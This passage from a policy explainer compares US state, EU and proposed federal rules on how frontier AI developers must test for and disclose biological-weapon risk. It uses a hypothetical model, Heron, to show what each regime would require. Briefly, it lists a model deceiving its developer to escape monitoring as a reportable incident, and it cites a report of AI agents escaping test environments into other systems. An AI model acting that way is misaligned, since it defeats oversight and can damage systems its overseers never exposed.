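The NIST sandbox has the broadest entry criteria of the three and would be the most useful for checking claims about safety. A developer might bring in a method for screening users, or an evaluator might bring in a new test of biological AI models. But section 5 does not mention AI, and NIST would decide what to accept. The annual report would cover the work on governance and any promising strategies, but not the results of each test, and NIST would not have to publish it.

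The bill's timetable also limits what the sandbox could contribute. The White House science office would have 90 days to write a plan for improving biosecurity oversight and another 90 to start carrying it out. It would have to consider the sandbox's findings as it carried out the plan, but NIST could take a year just to open the sandbox, so the first findings might arrive after the main decisions.

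NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* treated S. 3741 as still pending on 12 November 2026. NTI wants the bill's sponsors to merge it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and aim for enactment early in the next Congress. If S. 3741 does not pass before that Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse, as the defence sandbox bill did.

### Openness, fairness and security

Restricted access conflicts with the expectation of most journals and many funders that scientists will make their data and tools openly available, so that others can reproduce the work and build on it. Several people told Carter and Butchello that they had to negotiate with publishers over what they could hold back. Such negotiations can succeed. After a study in *Science* produced data and tools that could be misused, Microsoft and the non-profit IBBIS arranged tiered access to them. The US government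 had been unable to arrange a private channel of this kind for the influenza papers in 2012.

Checks on users can also be unfair, because proving legitimacy is harder for people at new or poorly funded institutions, particularly in the Global South, than for people at established ones. One person Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted a human to make these decisions, not an automatic filter. Another warned that some scientists may not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests could make them targets of funding cuts or intimidation. A facility run by the US government could put off foreign users for similar reasons.

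But an open model is not necessarily accessible. A biologist who cannot program or pay for computing may get nothing from a free download, and a simple API could help her much more. This is one of the best arguments for hosting riskier models instead of releasing them, because hosting benefits researchers as well as security.

The main security objection is that these measures are too weak. NTI's framework is voluntary, and a careful developer achieves little if another group releases a similar model openly. Requiring an institutional email address would not stop a malicious university employee. Carter and Butchello concede that many methods for monitoring use are underdeveloped. A public facility could also increase the risk by gathering hazardous models and data in one place, where one mistake in its network settings could expose all of them.

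Laboratories and scientists both have reason to keep the number of restricted models small. A laboratory can vet 20 applicants carefully but not 2,000, and restricting fewer models interferes less with ordinary science. Even a small organisation that Carter and Butchello studied expected to spend staff time on every applicant and pay legal fees for data-use agreements. No standard licence exists for biological AI tools.

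Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. Funders could also require these developers to include a page in their paper stating the model's risk level, the data excluded, the safety tests and their results, and the terms of access. A university group could write that page without a safety department, and readers could check its claims.

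## What the law requires developers to disclose

No law requires a university group to publish a model card. The main disclosure laws cover companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, that develop very large general-purpose models. The European Union's AI Act has applied to these models since August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) came into force in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The American laws mainly require developers to tell the public about a newly released model, while the European rules mainly require them to tell a regulator.

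### Three sets of rules

SB 53 grew out of a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who set out principles for new laws in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, SB 53 requires disclosure instead of limiting what models can do, in the hope that later policy can draw on the information.

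The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do so by giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon, for example. The definition covers much smaller attacks than OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. California's definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form somewhere other than an AI model, so an uplift study that compares a model with the internet is directly relevant to whether the exclusion applies.

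New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended text (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) repeats most of California's definitions and duties word for word.

The EU's AI Act sets general duties, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess four risks, including the risk that a model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed.

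| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who must report on biological risk | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
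| What they must report at release | Summaries of the risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators | The same | A full report on the tests, the results, the safeguards and the reasons for release |
| Who sees it | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary if that is needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The same | For the public summary, commercial sensitivity and the effectiveness of safeguards |
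| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties for a large company differ greatly. If a developer had $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU could fine it up to $600 million. California could fine it $1 million for each violation, which is 0.005% of its revenue.

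A developer that passes the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million has lighter duties in both states. It must publish facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it does not have to publish anything about biological tests. It must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements, although the civil penalties in the table apply only to the larger developers. Neither state's law covers biological AI models such as Evo 2 and ESM3, because they were not designed for general use and their developers used far less computing than the threshold.

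The RAISE Act also differs from SB 53 in ways that could matter later. New York requires a developer's safety framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each required topic, while California's version does not use the word "detail". New York is also creating a dedicated office, funded by the developers, that can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, so it could ask for human baselines or answer formats without a new law. Developers can already register with the office, and the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

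Neither state automatically receives an unredacted copy of what a developer publishes at release. The developer must describe each redaction and the reason for it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. State officials do receive confidential summaries of risk assessments for models that a company uses internally, normally every three months. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made those assessments public and set the maximum penalty at $10 million, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature.

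### One test result under three laws

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue releases a model called Heron. Before release, the developer tested Heron on a private set of 300 questions about laboratory troubleshooting, giving it a search tool and several attempts at each question. Heron scored 58%, and specialists averaged 25%. The developer concluded that Heron might help novices and added filters before releasing it.

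Then in March the filters fail for a month, though nobody seems to have come to harm. In June an attacker uses Heron's expert-level help to make a biological weapon that injures 60 people.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 58% score | The public gets a summary of the results, which may omit the number | The same | The AI Office gets the score; the public may get a general description |
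| The test method | The public gets a summary of the assessment, which may omit the search tool and the repeated attempts | The same, unless the new office requires more | The AI Office gets the method and at least five random samples of questions and answers |
| The filter failure in March | No incident report required | No incident report required | Probably an updated report to the AI Office, if the failure undermines the case for releasing Heron |
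| The attack in June | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence; later, anonymised totals for legislators and the governor | The new state office, in confidence; later, anonymised totals for state leaders | The AI Office |

In California, Heron's developer could write that the model "performed strongly on a troubleshooting test" and that it had applied stronger protections. This would probably count as a summary, a term that SB 53 does not define. The developer could not write that Heron performed poorly, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the developer could comply with the law and still meet few of the STREAM criteria, since the summary would omit the number of questions, the human baseline and the effort put into elicitation.

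The AI Office would be much better able to criticise the test. The random samples resemble the sample questions that Reed and colleagues found missing from all three model reports they graded. However, the EU's arrangement depends on the ability of a small group of officials, and outside specialists might never learn that the test was flawed.

The March failure resembles the gap that Anthropic found in its own biological filters. Under both state laws, a critical safety incident requires one of the following:

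- Someone gains access to or alters the model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Running a model for a month without filters meets none of these conditions if nobody is hurt. Anthropic's gap, in which staff found no clearly concerning misuse, apparently would not have required an incident report either. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, and a law that requires reports only after casualties leaves AI regulators without that source of evidence.

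The developer might still have broken the law by not following its own safety framework. Both states can penalise a large developer for this, so a framework that promised filters on every platform would create a duty to keep them running. Officials could act only after learning of the failure, but SB 53 protects employees responsible for addressing these risks if they report a violation.

After the June attack, California would keep the incident report out of public records. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report that combines and anonymises information about incidents. If the state received only two or three incident reports in a year, officials might have to remove almost everything of interest to keep the companies anonymous.

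States also need a secure way to share such records with one another. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using a platform that financial regulators already run.

### Audits in Illinois and new bills in California

Illinois goes further than the other two states. Its law, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The safety framework and audit requirements begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm regards the three similar state laws as a de facto national standard because developers will offer the same models throughout the country.

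A compliance audit might show that Heron's developer ran every test promised in its framework, but not whether 300 troubleshooting questions were a good test. It would be more useful for finding a problem like the March failure, provided the auditor checked the filters instead of reading a description of them.

California's rules may change again. On 7 December 2026, legislators introduced several AI bills for the 2027 session, including AB 1 and SB 27, neither of which is law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorses AB 1 as a way to strengthen SB 53, although he expects its sponsors to fix some technical problems. The more aggressive SB 27 would add transparency requirements and limit the computing power companies can use for some purposes, according to White (2026), in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

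### Washington's voluntary system

The Congressional Research Service reported that Congress had enacted no general AI law by mid-November 2026. Recent federal biosecurity policies also impose no duties on most AI developers. A July policy on high-risk life-sciences research does not prohibit purely computational work, including model development, unless it involves a country or organisation of concern. A November policy on DNA orders applies mainly to suppliers and their customers.

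The federal government instead relies on access to models before their release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls this a licensing system in practice.

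Officials might learn a lot about a model's biological abilities this way, but the public learns very little. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which tests the government runs or what result would lead it to object, and developers cannot plan for an unpublished standard.

Members of Congress have proposed several alternatives. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the first three below. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

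- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models.
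- **The Great American AI Act**, a bipartisan discussion draft, would require an independent third party to assess developers, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center at George Washington University. It would also override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years, as Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports.

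The Great American AI Act could replace California's published summaries with a stronger outside check, or it could weaken disclosure if the final text requires less publication than the states do. Nobody had formally introduced it when Newsweek's report came out in December. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill, including the biosecurity bill S. 3741, that has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

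### European enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). It could therefore test Heron if it found the developer's report unconvincing, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act authorises state officials to do.

On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The investigations would concern agents that escaped from test environments and entered other systems, not biology. But they could settle whether the AI Act's exemption for research covers what a company does with a model before release, as some lawyers argue. If it does, the Commission may have little authority over an accident during a biological evaluation.

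### What Anthropic wants from a federal law

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a proposal for regulating advanced AI, written mainly for the US federal government. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it already publishes system cards and regular risk reports, so a law requiring them would burden it less than it would a rival that does not.

Under the proposal, large developers would have to test their models for four risks, including biological weapons, and publish a summary of the methods and results. They would publish a risk report at least every six months. A reader with only the public version should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk.

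Anthropic would require developers to engage an independent evaluator because "self-assessment is not enough". The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, use the company's most capable models and publish a review that includes whether the redactions were appropriate. This would fill an important gap in the state laws, which let developers redact for public safety without requiring anyone outside the company to see what they removed. Anthropic also suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign them at random in high-stakes cases, so that companies can't choose the most lenient.

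A government agency would receive incident reports and could seek penalties that rise with a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic is less definite about blocking dangerous models and offers lawmakers several options. Under one, the agency could act if a developer had not published a required report, or if the developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. But one suggested safeguard against overreach would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, so it could do nothing about a danger that government scientists had found but both the company and the evaluator had missed.

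Anthropic's proposal is broader than SB 53 in some ways. For example, it would count the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. But it is narrower in others. SB 53 requires a report for every new frontier model, while the proposal would require a system card only if a model was materially more capable than its predecessors in one of the four areas or had materially weaker safeguards. A developer could then release a series of slightly better models and argue that none of them needed a card. The regular risk reports would partly make up for this.

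### Should publication be mandatory?

Supporters of mandatory publication want evidence that outsiders can compare. California's legislature found that some developers were not reporting consistently or fully enough. Ho and Berg's review supports that finding, since four of the eight developers it covered had published no biorisk evaluations. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, adds that policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early but could leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Disclosure produces evidence in the meantime. Several contributors to the report have since joined AI companies or the California office that receives incident reports.

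Publication also makes developers accountable for what they write. A company can quietly drop a voluntary safety framework. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its framework, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Readers would want a company to explain a change like Anthropic's rewording of its threshold for novel weapons.

Support for this approach crosses political lines. John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation for fear of slowing AI development. Some companies were less enthusiastic.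 According to the California State Assembly, the trade group TechNet opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it.

A real concern is that developers will do only what SB 53 lists. The law encourages them to match the industry's best practice but does not require it, and it accepts any system card that contains the required summaries. OpenAI can count markers, Anthropic can make an overall judgement and a third company can write two vague paragraphs, and all three may comply. The law guarantees that some evidence exists, but not that it can be compared across developers. A common template would help, and New York's office seems to have the authority to write one.

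The state laws limit the risk of leaking hazardous detail by requiring only summaries and letting developers redact anything whose publication would endanger public safety. Developers do not have to describe a redaction fully if the description would itself do harm. Full methods would be riskier to publish, so they belong with a regulator or an independent evaluator. However, a government office that holds many companies' unpublished findings is an attractive target for thieves.

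The most serious objection to mandatory publication is that it gives developers a reason to test less. A company that finds a dangerous ability has to summarise it for customers, journalists and possibly a court, and it can avoid the embarrassment by never looking. Similarly, if the state can punish a developer for breaking the promises in its safety framework, the legally safest choice is to promise very little.

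SB 53 only partly solves this problem. A large developer must explain how it defines and assesses dangerous capabilities, but it chooses the thresholds and tests, and the law sets no minimum for the number or quality of those tests. Heron's developer could drop its troubleshooting test from next year's framework and use an easier one. The EU's rules are stronger because the AI Act requires providers of the riskiest models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. A developer therefore cannot avoid its duties by not testing. Anthropic's proposal also combines a duty to test with a duty to publish. A disclosure law that doesn't require testing may be hardest on the developers that test most carefully.
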